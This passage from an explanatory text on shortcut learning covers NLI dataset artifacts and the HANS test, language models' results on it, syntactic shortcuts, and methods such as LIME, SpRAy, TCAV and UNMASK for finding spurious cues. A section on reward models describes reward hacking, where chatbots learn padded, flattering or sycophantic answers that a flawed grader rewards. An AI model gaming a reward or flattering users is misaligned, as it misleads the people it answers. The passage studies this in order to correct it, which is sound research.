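The classifier reached these scores by combining many weak cues. Each of the five words most indicative of contradiction in MultiNLI appears in at most 7.6% of the contradictions. Sentence length is another cue. In SNLI, half of the hypotheses with at least 12 words are neutral.

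A model given both sentences might not rely on such cues. To test this, Gururangan and colleagues split the test pairs into "easy" ones, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of three models given both sentences scored 87.6% on the easy MultiNLI pairs and 64.1% on the hard ones. A model that gave the same answers as the hypothesis-only classifier would have scored zero on the hard pairs, so the best model clearly used the premise too. The gap suggests that it also used the cues, although the easy pairs may be easier for other reasons.

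In MultiNLI, the rare combination is a sentence that contains a negation word but does not contradict the premise. The smallest group is entailments with a negation word, which make up only 0.7% of the training pairs in the usual worst-group benchmark, according to *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020).

Deleting the easy pairs from the training data would not solve the problem. If every contradiction containing "no" were removed, the word would remain in entailments and neutral sentences and become a cue for those instead. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing the cues across the labels. Choosing the writers carefully also helps. In *IndoNLI* (2021), an Indonesian dataset, the three words most strongly associated with contradiction were all negations when lay people wrote the sentences, but only one of the three was when experts did.

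### Sentences with the same words and a different meaning

The hypothesis-only test can't detect a cue that depends on both sentences. In SNLI, 8.8% of the entailed hypotheses contain only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others, probably because workers often wrote entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise. A model could therefore learn to answer "entailment" whenever the words overlap.

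*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced a test called HANS to detect three versions of this rule. The last column of the table shows how many MultiNLI training pairs support each version and how many contradict it.

| Rule: a sentence implies | Pair for which the rule fails | For / against |
|---|---|---|
| Anything made from its words (lexical overlap) | "The doctor was paid by the actor." "The doctor paid the actor." | 2,158 / 261 |
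| Any unbroken run of its words (subsequence) | "The doctor near the actor danced." "The actor danced." | 1,274 / 72 |
| Any complete grammatical unit in it (constituent) | "If the artist slept, the actor ran." "The artist slept." | 1,004 / 58 |

Even the 261 exceptions are weaker evidence against the overlap rule than they seem, because a model can keep that rule and handle 133 of them with an extra rule about negation. In those 133, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis doesn't, as when "I don't care" is paired with "I care".

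HANS has 30,000 sentence pairs generated from 30 templates. The hypothesis follows from the premise in half of them, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MultiNLI. One ignored word order, one processed the words in order, and one used grammatical trees. The fourth was BERT, a network pretrained on a lot of text and among the best models of the time.

| Model | MultiNLI | HANS, entailed | Overlap, not entailed | Subsequence, not entailed | Constituent, not entailed |
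|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No word order (DA) | 72% | 97–100% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| Words in order (ESIM) | 77% | 98–100% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| Trees (SPINN) | 67% | 93–96% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 95–99% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

All four models answered "entailment" almost every time. BERT was wrong on every pair in which the subject and object had swapped places.

The sentences are somewhat odd, and crowd workers scored only 76% on a sample of them. But the workers were about equally accurate on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed pairs (77%), so their mistakes did not follow the overlap rule. Three linguists scored 97% on average.

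BERT had probably learned enough grammar to do better, since an earlier study had found it good at matching verbs to their subjects. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs from the HANS templates to the training data, enlarging it by about 8%. BERT then scored almost 100% on every part of HANS, and its MultiNLI score rose from 84.1% to 84.4%.

The repair was less general than this suggests. When the researchers left some templates out of the added pairs, BERT's accuracy on entailed passive sentences, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists", fell from 100% to 0%. The added pairs still included passive sentences with the opposite label, so BERT may have learned another shortcut, that a passive premise means "not entailed".

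Repairs that leave HANS-like pairs out of the training data may achieve less. *UNMASK* (2026) presents a tool that searches text classifiers for shortcuts. Among the paper's repairs that preserved accuracy on entailments, the best raised BERT's accuracy on the three misleading types from 10% to 55%, from 1% to 19% and from 5% to 35%.

### What larger language models do

Large language models can attempt such pairs without any training on MultiNLI. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested several on HANS by asking the question directly:

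| Model | Entailed | Overlap, not entailed | Subsequence, not entailed | Constituent, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96–97% | 100.0% | 73.5% | 80.0% |
| Gemini-Pro | 78–89% | 97.7% | 48.6% | 47.2% |
| Llama 2 Chat, 70B | 62–78% | 40.7% | 53.8% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 Chat, 13B | 96–100% | 42.2% | 6.0% | 0.8% |

GPT-4 largely no longer followed the overlap rule, while the smaller Llama model still followed the other two rules. When the prompt included three solved examples from MultiNLI, the larger Llama model also answered "entailment" nearly every time and got less than 4% of the misleading pairs right.

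In contrast, *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) found that one or more solved examples greatly improved accuracy on HANS. Madaan and colleagues tested models without chat training, which may need examples to understand the task. Their examples also seem to have come from HANS itself, whereas Yuan and colleagues used examples from MultiNLI, in which overlapping words usually go with entailment. Madaan and colleagues found hardly any HANS text in the training data of two models they built themselves, so memorisation is unlikely to explain good scores. Very small models still struggle. Gemma 3 1B scored 52.3%, close to guessing, in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026).

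Yuan and colleagues also tested negation words by adding a true but irrelevant phrase, such as "and green is not red", to the end of MultiNLI hypotheses. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%. Part of this drop probably occurred because the text was strange, since repeated phrases without a negation, such as "and red is red", also reduced accuracy, to 67.4%.

GPT-4 is an old model by now. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight language models, including newer ones such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.7. They deleted all the nouns from each pair and measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing remained:

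R = 100 × (accuracy without nouns − chance) / (normal accuracy − chance)

Without its nouns, the contradiction about the bamboo seller would read "A is not taking for any of her". A person can't tell whether this follows from the premise, but it still contains "not". OLMo 3 32B scored 89.3% on MultiNLI with nouns and had an R of 70, so it got about 73% right without them. On ANLI, whose writers tried to fool strong models, OLMo's R was only 19. Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, had similar R values on MultiNLI (43) and ANLI (38).

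A model might do well on damaged MultiNLI pairs because it has memorised the originals. To rule this out, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made new pairs from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Some hypotheses imitated the style of MultiNLI, while others avoided its best-known cues. All eight models labelled 93% to 98% of the intact cue-free pairs correctly, so they can draw such inferences without those cues.

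With nouns removed, the seven models tested kept 50% to 75% of their advantage on the MultiNLI-style pairs and 37% to 57% on the cue-free pairs. When the researchers kept only nouns and verbs, which removed words such as "not" and "never", the models kept less of their advantage on the MultiNLI-style pairs (42% to 59%) than on the cue-free pairs (62% to 74%). This is good evidence that the models can exploit the cues. The exact figures are less certain because two language models wrote the hypotheses, a single volunteer checked most of them, and the cue-free hypotheses were longer.

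As with texture and shape, this removal test can't show which evidence a model follows when a cue conflicts with the meaning of an intact sentence. The high scores on cue-free pairs are reassuring, but a more direct test would use ordinary entailment pairs that contain "never".

### Grammatical patterns tied to kinds of facts

A cue in text can also be more abstract than a word. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied sequences of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, name, verb. One model they tested answered "France" both to "Where is Paris located?" and to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a nonsense question with the same pattern.

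To control the link between grammatical pattern and subject, they took facts from a database derived from Wikipedia. Each fact connects two items, such as Paris and France, and belongs to one of 17 kinds, such as the country of a place or the genre of a work. They gave each kind its own grammatical pattern and wrote vague sentences to fit it, such as one saying that the first item "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" the second. The training set had 21,606 examples.

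They then trained three sizes of OLMo-2, an open language model, on these sentences and tested whether each could supply the second item. In the recombined test, a fact about a country might appear in the pattern for genres. The models had been trained on both the facts and the patterns, but never in that combination.

| OLMo-2 Instruct | Usual pattern | Pattern from another kind of fact | Drop |
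|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 93% | 42% | 51 points |
| 7B | 92% | 51% | 41 points |
| 13B | 94% | 40% | 54 points |

The largest model was 93% accurate whether synonyms or antonyms replaced words in the usual sentence, so the meaning of those words had little influence. But accuracy fell to between 13% and 24% when random words filled the pattern, so the pattern alone was not sufficient.

The experiment shows that a language model can learn such a link, but probably exaggerates the harm. The sentences were so vague that the pattern was often the best indication of which fact to supply. For example, Paris has "an established relationship" with France, but also with the Seine and with many writers, and the pattern is the only clear evidence of which one is meant. The link also had no exceptions in training, as in the tank story. A clear question in an unusual pattern would be a fairer test of whether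 grammar overrides meaning.

Shaib and colleagues also looked for the effect in models they had not trained. They compared familiar and unfamiliar instruction templates, reworded with synonyms, on a sentiment task with short texts. OLMo-2-7B scored 85% with familiar templates and 48% with unfamiliar ones, and GPT-4o scored 69% and 36%. Llama-4-Maverick scored 33% with both.

These drops are weak evidence. The researchers didn't know which templates each model had encountered with which examples, so they counted a template as familiar if the model answered correctly with its original wording. A model that fails with one wording will usually also do worse with a close synonym, whatever the reason for the failure. Shaib and colleagues call the results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative because they could not confirm that these models had trained on the relevant data. They did not test reasoning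 models.

### Long and flattering answers

Chatbots learn partly from a second model that grades their answers. To build this reward model, developers show people two answers to the same request and record which one they prefer. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and training adjusts the scores to fit the recorded choices, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula:

probability that people prefer answer A = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

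For example, if A scores one point more than B, the predicted probability is 73%. The developers then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores.

Suppose people chose the longer answer in 70% of the comparisons, perhaps because careful answers tend to be long. A reward model that measured only length would match their choices 70% of the time. A reward model may also learn to reward an agreeable tone or sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with them whether or not they are right.

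Such a shortcut can do more damage in a reward model than in an image classifier. A cow classifier receives pictures of cows on sand only as often as people take them. But if padding raises the reward model's score, training the chatbot produces more padded answers, and long but bad answers, which were rare in the reward model's training data, become common. Researchers call this reward hacking.

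Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, proposed a correction called PRISM that covers several cues at once. A program measures the length and vocabulary of each answer, and GPT-4o rates properties such as sycophancy from 0 to 10. The training loss becomes

loss = −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − λ₁K) + λ₂R

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the function in the Bradley–Terry formula.

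K is close to 1 when the two answers have similar cues and close to 0 when they differ a lot. Subtracting K makes the model learn more from pairs in which length or flattery can't explain the choice. The effect is small because λ₁ is at most 0.1. For two answers with equal scores and identical cues, the gradient on the scores increases by about 5%. R is the sum of the squared correlations between the scores and each cue within a batch of answers, so a correlation of 0.6 with length adds 0.36 to R.

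Ye and colleagues used PRISM to train a reward model based on Llama 3 with eight billion parameters. On RewardBench, a test of whether reward models prefer the better answer, it averaged 87.8%, compared with 84.7% for an ordinary reward model of the same size and 87.0% for the best competing method. On RM-Bench, which includes subtle differences in content and style, a PRISM model based on Llama 3.1 scored 71.0% and the next best model 70.1%. The scores that the ordinary model gave to answers on this test correlated strongly with length and more weakly with tone and sycophancy, while PRISM's correlations were all close to zero. Chatbots trained with PRISM won more comparisons against GPT-4 than those trained with three other reward models.

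Accuracy improves modestly, and some hard cases remain unsolved. On the hardest level of RM-Bench, PRISM ranked the better answer higher 46.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing, while another model reached 53.0%.

A correlation of zero may also be the wrong goal. If thorough answers are both longer and better, an accurate score should correlate with length. The list of cues includes GPT-4o's rating of helpfulness, which is arguably part of what a reward model should measure.

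### When nobody can list the groups

For negation in MultiNLI, a developer can list six groups, because each of the three labels can occur with or without a negation word. A chatbot's task has no short list of labels. Even in the artificial data of Shaib and colleagues, 17 kinds of facts and 17 sentence patterns make 289 combinations, and the training set covered 17 of them. Real requests have far more subjects and patterns, and answer length has no natural boundary between "short" and "long".

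It is also not always clear which attribute is spurious. Agreeing with the user is correct when the user is right, and a long answer is correct when the user asks for detail. A developer would have to label each answer by judging it together with its request, and Ye and colleagues note that such labels are hard to get for preference data. They used GPT-4o's ratings instead, but those ratings may depend on shortcuts too.

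Rare combinations are also harder to recognise in text than in images. Most people would notice that a cow on a beach is unusual, but a question about food in Paris looks ordinary even if the training data used its grammatical pattern almost entirely for geography. If a chatbot answered "France", the user would probably take it for a random mistake.

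## The wolf-and-snow classifier: finding a shortcut nobody has named

Most of the tests and repairs described so far work only if someone has already thought of the shortcut. To find shortcuts nobody has thought of, developers often use explanations, which estimate which parts of an input led to a model's answer. The standard example is a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. People who retell it often leave out that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin trained the classifier badly on purpose in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), to see whether people would notice.

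### LIME and the husky in the snow

The researchers picked 20 photographs by hand so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Two of the four combinations of animal and background were therefore missing, as in the tank story. They passed the photographs through the first layers of Inception, a pretrained Google network, and fitted a linear classifier to the output. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

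Their explanation method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), needs only the classifier's answers and no access to its inner workings. To explain the answer "wolf" for one photograph, the program takes these steps:

1. Divide the photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Make many copies, grey out a random selection of patches in each, and record how probable the classifier considers "wolf" for each copy.
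3. Fit a simple model that predicts this probability by adding up one weight for every visible patch.
4. Highlight the few patches with the largest weights.

The fit in step 3 minimises

sum over all copies of e^(−D²/σ²) × (classifier's probability − simple model's prediction)²

where D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ determines how quickly the influence of distant copies fades. Suppose a photograph has only two patches, the snow and the animal. The classifier gives "wolf" a probability of 90% when both are visible, 85% for the snow alone, 15% for the animal alone and 10% for neither. A base of 10%, plus 75 points for the snow and 5 for the animal, reproduces all four numbers, so LIME highlights the snow.

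The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions. Eight were right, but the classifier had labeled a wolf without snow as a husky and a husky in snow as a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing LIME's explanations for the same photographs.

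| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Explanations probably helped, but the experiment made the shortcut easy to find. Two of the ten photographs contradicted the snow rule, and almost half of the students had mentioned the snow before they saw any explanation. The experiment also had no comparison group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations. In the collection of cows and camels, where 5% of the photographs are exceptions, ten random photographs would include no exception about 60% of the time. An explanation could still help in those cases, because it can highlight the background even when the classifier's answer is right.

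Ribeiro and colleagues also examined a shortcut that they had not planted. They trained a classifier to distinguish messages about Christianity from messages about atheism in a collection of online discussions. It classified 94.0% of the held-out messages correctly, but LIME highlighted words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. On websites about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3%. A version trained without many of these words did worse on the held-out messages (88.6%) but better on the websites (69.0%). Online workers with no expertise in machine learning were good at using the explanations to pick the version that did better on the websites. A developer who went by held-out accuracy would have picked the other one.

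### Clever Hans and the horse watermark

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) describe an image classifier that had accidentally learned to get the right answers from an irrelevant cue, like the horse Clever Hans. They also mention the wolf classifier as a similar case, but don't say that it was staged.

They compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 kinds of object. One was a neural network pretrained on ImageNet, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small edge patterns in each area of the picture. The two were almost equally good at finding horses, with average precision (a measure of how well a classifier ranks pictures that contain the object above those that don't) of 81.6% and 80.5%.

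The researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation to see what each classifier relied on. This method starts with the classifier's output score and passes it back through the calculation. Each unit's share of the score, called its relevance, is divided among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. For example, if a unit with a relevance of 6 received signals of 1 and 2, those inputs get 2 and 4. The shares that reach the pixels add up to the original score and form a heat map.

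The heat map highlighted the horse and rider for the network, but a copyright watermark in the lower left corner for the Fisher vector classifier. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a watermark, and nobody had noticed for almost a decade. When the researchers erased the watermark from a horse picture, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and it labelled a sports car "horse" when they added the watermark to the car's picture. The classifier's design probably made the shortcut easier to learn, because it has separate inputs for separate areas of the picture and can give the corner a large weight.

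People had found the watermark by looking at individual heat maps, which takes too long for a whole collection. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the heat maps into groups. SpRAy computes a heat map for every picture of a class, shrinks all the maps to the same small size, and measures how similar they are. It then calculates a series of numbers (eigenvalues) from these similarities. A large jump between two successive numbers indicates that the maps form clearly separate groups. A person looks at a few examples from each group and decides whether the classifier's strategy is legitimate.

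For horses, the groups showed four strategies: the horse and rider, the watermark in upright pictures, the watermark in wide pictures, and hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding. The watermark probably formed two groups because resizing the maps put it in different places.

SpRAy also found a shortcut in the network that had ignored the watermark. People had missed it when they inspected heat maps for all 20 classes. The network needed square pictures, so its developers had filled the empty borders by repeating the outermost pixels. In pictures of aeroplanes, this usually produced a plain blue strip, which the network had learned to use to recognise aeroplanes. Changing how the borders were filled strongly affected its answers.

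### Tests with people who had no warning

In these cases the cue was visible, and someone looked at pictures that contained it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations also work under less favourable conditions. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognise dog breeds. In each task, they added an artificial cue (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to the images of one class. For comparison, they trained other networks without the cue.

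They tested three kinds of explanation:

- Four methods produced heat maps.
- A method called TCAV tests whether a class depends on a concept that the user supplies as a set of example pictures. It finds the direction in the network's internal signals that separates these examples from other pictures, then checks whether a small step in that direction raises the score for the class.
- Influence functions estimate which training pictures had the largest effect on the answer for a new picture.

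The researchers scored the similarity between heat maps on a scale where unrelated pictures get almost 0 and identical ones get 1. On tagged hand X-rays, the maps for networks that relied on the tag scored between 0.65 and 0.81 against an ideal map that highlights only the tag, so someone who looked at tagged X-rays could see the tag highlighted. But the maps for normal networks, which didn't use the tag, still scored between 0.46 and 0.61. For dog breeds, the scores were 0.71 to 0.88 for networks that relied on the tag and 0.73 to 0.81 for normal ones, so a highlighted tag was hardly any evidence that the network used it. None of the heat-map methods reliably revealed the blur.

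On hand X-rays without a tag, the maps for the two kinds of network had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 with three methods and 0.75 with the fourth. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that such maps would not alert a developer to the shortcut. The low scores alone don't establish this, since they mean the maps looked quite different. But a developer usually has no normal network to compare with, and a difference in the maps would not identify a tag that isn't in the picture.

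TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but it did not detect the blur. Testing only medical concepts, such as the bones of the wrist, gave no sign that anything was wrong. Influence functions pointed to tagged training pictures only if the user had chosen a tagged picture to explain.

The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some participants knew that the classifier might rely on spurious cues and others did not. The table gives the median answers on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"):

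| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the shortcut model. Heat maps and TCAV made people without a warning a little more cautious, lowering their median rating of the model from 4 to 3. But 3 is the middle of the scale and would probably not stop a release. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), a later comparison of explanation methods, offers more hope that some of them can reveal unknown cues.

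These results are compatible with the successes. A heat map led Dietterich's team to notice the bubbles in their insect photographs, but the bubbles were visible in the pictures and obviously irrelevant to the insect. A blurred background is harder to see, and its irrelevance is less obvious.

### The right region and the wrong feature

A heat map can also give false reassurance, because it combines the effects of colour, texture, size and sharpness into a single number for each pixel. The map will highlight the wolf whether the classifier uses the colour of its fur or the shape of its head. The glaucoma networks that responded to the size of the optic disc are a real example.

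LIME has a related limitation. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels a photograph "retro" because of its sepia tone. Hiding patches of the photograph cannot reveal the model's reliance on the tone, because the tone is everywhere, but converting the whole photograph to ordinary colours would.

### Changing the cue and watching the answer

That conversion is an intervention test, in which someone changes only the suspected cue and checks whether the answer changes. A heat map is a calculation about the model and depends on the rules of the method, whereas an intervention measures what the model does. Adebayo and colleagues themselves used one to establish which of their networks had a shortcut. They added the cue to pictures that the network had assigned to other classes and calculated

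spurious score = share of these pictures that switch to the class associated with the cue

They counted a network as relying on the cue if the score was above 0.85, and as normal if the score was below 0.1 for every cue and class.

An intervention also distinguishes a cue that the model uses from one that merely accompanies the label in the data. The text tool *UNMASK* automates this test. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes patterns, each written as a small program that returns true or false for any text. The tool keeps patterns that are associated with the same label in two separate parts of the data. A language model then rewrites examples to remove each pattern while preserving the meaning, and the tool measures how much the classifier's probability for the associated label falls.

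The tool selected ten patterns, including overlapping words and negation, from MultiNLI, the collection of sentence pairs. The rewriting test confirmed nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa, a later model of the same type. One pattern combined "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. It multiplied the odds of its label by ten in the data, but removing it had no reliable effect on either model.

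To check for false alarms, the researchers applied the test to two collections of film reviews labelled as positive or negative. It confirmed none of the 13 patterns that had enough examples. They had expected this, because words such as "wonderful" are part of the task itself. The classifier may still rely on such words, because an edit that preserves a positive opinion has to leave or insert other positive words, which the classifier can use instead. An intervention can therefore miss a cue when another cue can replace it.

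Edits can also change more than intended. In a check of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 still had the right label. When a sentence contained several suspected patterns, the program usually removed them together, so the measured effect may overstate each one's importance. For pictures, a useful control is an equally large but irrelevant change, such as the random patches that DeGrave and colleagues swapped between X-rays.

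The patterns can also serve as group labels for repairing a model. In a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or harmless, the tool recovered six of the eight identity groups that people had annotated, missing "male" and "female". Retraining BERT's last layer with groups based on the patterns raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, compared with 70.1% in an earlier study that used labels assigned by people. But the tool can only find patterns that a short program can detect, which excludes many differences in topic and style.

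### Searches in sounds, pictures and medical data

*Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) combines explanations with automatic descriptions. A program hides random tenth-of-a-second pieces of a recording to find the moments that most affect the classifier's output. It keeps the top 10% and silences the rest. Six audio-language models describe what remains, and a language model identifies sounds that recur in the descriptions of 30 recordings. The program reports a recurring sound if descriptions from at least three of the six models include it.

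To test the method, they trained five classifiers on recordings in which one target sound always came with another sound. The scores below average the accuracy on the target and the accuracy on all other classes:

| Target and accompanying sound | Test with the accompanying sound | Test without it | Sounds reported for the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 94% | 87% | Laughter, applause |
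| Dog, clock | 79% | 80% | Barking, sneezing, grunting, whimpering |
| Bird, wind | 89% | 71% | Chirping, continuous sound |
| Car, male speech | 90% | 77% | Male speech, car engine |
| Liquid, female speech | 85% | 58% | Speaking, splashing |

Four classifiers did significantly worse without the accompanying sound, so the researchers concluded that these had learned a shortcut. The method clearly identified three of the four shortcuts, but identified the fourth, wind, only as a "continuous sound". It correctly found no clock shortcut in the dog classifier.

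The test recordings with the accompanying sound were not the same ones as those without it, so comparing them gives weaker evidence than adding or removing the sound in the same recordings would. A bird classifier trained without wind scored 8 points higher on the windy recordings than on the others, which suggests that the windy ones were easier. Part of the 18-point drop for birds may therefore not be due to the shortcut. The drop for liquids is more convincing, because a classifier trained without speech scored 83% on both sets of recordings.

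For the five classifiers trained without the accompanying sounds, the method always identified the target sound and never the accompanying one. But for applause it also reported "beep", "crowd noise" and "explosion". "Explosion" was a wrong description of the applause itself, while most of the recordings did contain a crowd. A developer would have to listen to the recordings to tell a false alarm from another real shortcut.

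For vision-language models, Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, look for things that appear unusually often in the pictures a model ranks highest for a query. One model captions all the pictures, another extracts objects and descriptions from the captions, and the program calculates

over-representation = share of top-ranked pictures with the item − share of all pictures with the item

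Even with unreliable captions, the direction of the result is right on average if the captioner mentions an item more often when it is present than when it is absent. Suppose smiles appear in 42% of the top-ranked pictures and 30% of all pictures. A captioner that mentions 70% of the smiles, and wrongly mentions one in 10% of the pictures without a smile, would report smiles in 35.2% of the top-ranked pictures and 28% of all pictures. The difference shrinks from 12 percentage points to 7.2 but stays positive. This assumes that the captioner's error rates are the same in the top-ranked pictures as in the rest, which may not be true.

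Parent and colleagues could check 15 associations on a second collection of faces, and 14 had the same direction there. For instance, one model ranked pictures of Asian women and men disproportionately high for the query "person". A simple classifier using 16 of the discovered items could predict which pictures a model would rank in the top 5%, with an average AUC of 0.93. An item can predict the ranking for a legitimate reason, so the AUC doesn't measure how many of the items are shortcuts. On Waterbirds, the program extracted words such as "ocean" and "forest", which shows only that it can recognise the backgrounds. The method reports frequencies, and people have to judge whether an association is harmful.

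Other searches require more knowledge in advance. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, start with a known attribute, such as a patient's sex, and ask where in the pictures a model uses it. They compare the model's heat maps with those of two others, one trained to predict the attribute and one trained for the original task on balanced data. A region counts towards the shortcut if the model resembles the attribute predictor there, after allowing for what the balanced model explains. They sorted the resulting maps into groups and found several patterns within each of five collections, with different error rates, that an average over the whole collection would have hidden. But the method can't identify an attribute that nobody has thought of.

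*ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026), a software package for medical images, also needs labels for the suspected attribute. It combines more than 20 detectors, most of which check whether a network's internal features contain information about the attribute. The researchers ran 12 of the detectors on simulated data. When there was no shortcut, three of the 12 raised an alarm every time. Requiring at least seven detectors to agree eliminated the false alarms and still caught strong shortcuts, which triggered eight, but it missed weak ones, which triggered only five.

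On real chest X-rays, five to eight of 13 detectors responded to patients' sex, age or race. Excluding the three unreliable detectors reduced this to two to five of ten. Cajas and colleagues caution that a network may encode an attribute, such as a patient's sex, without relying on it.
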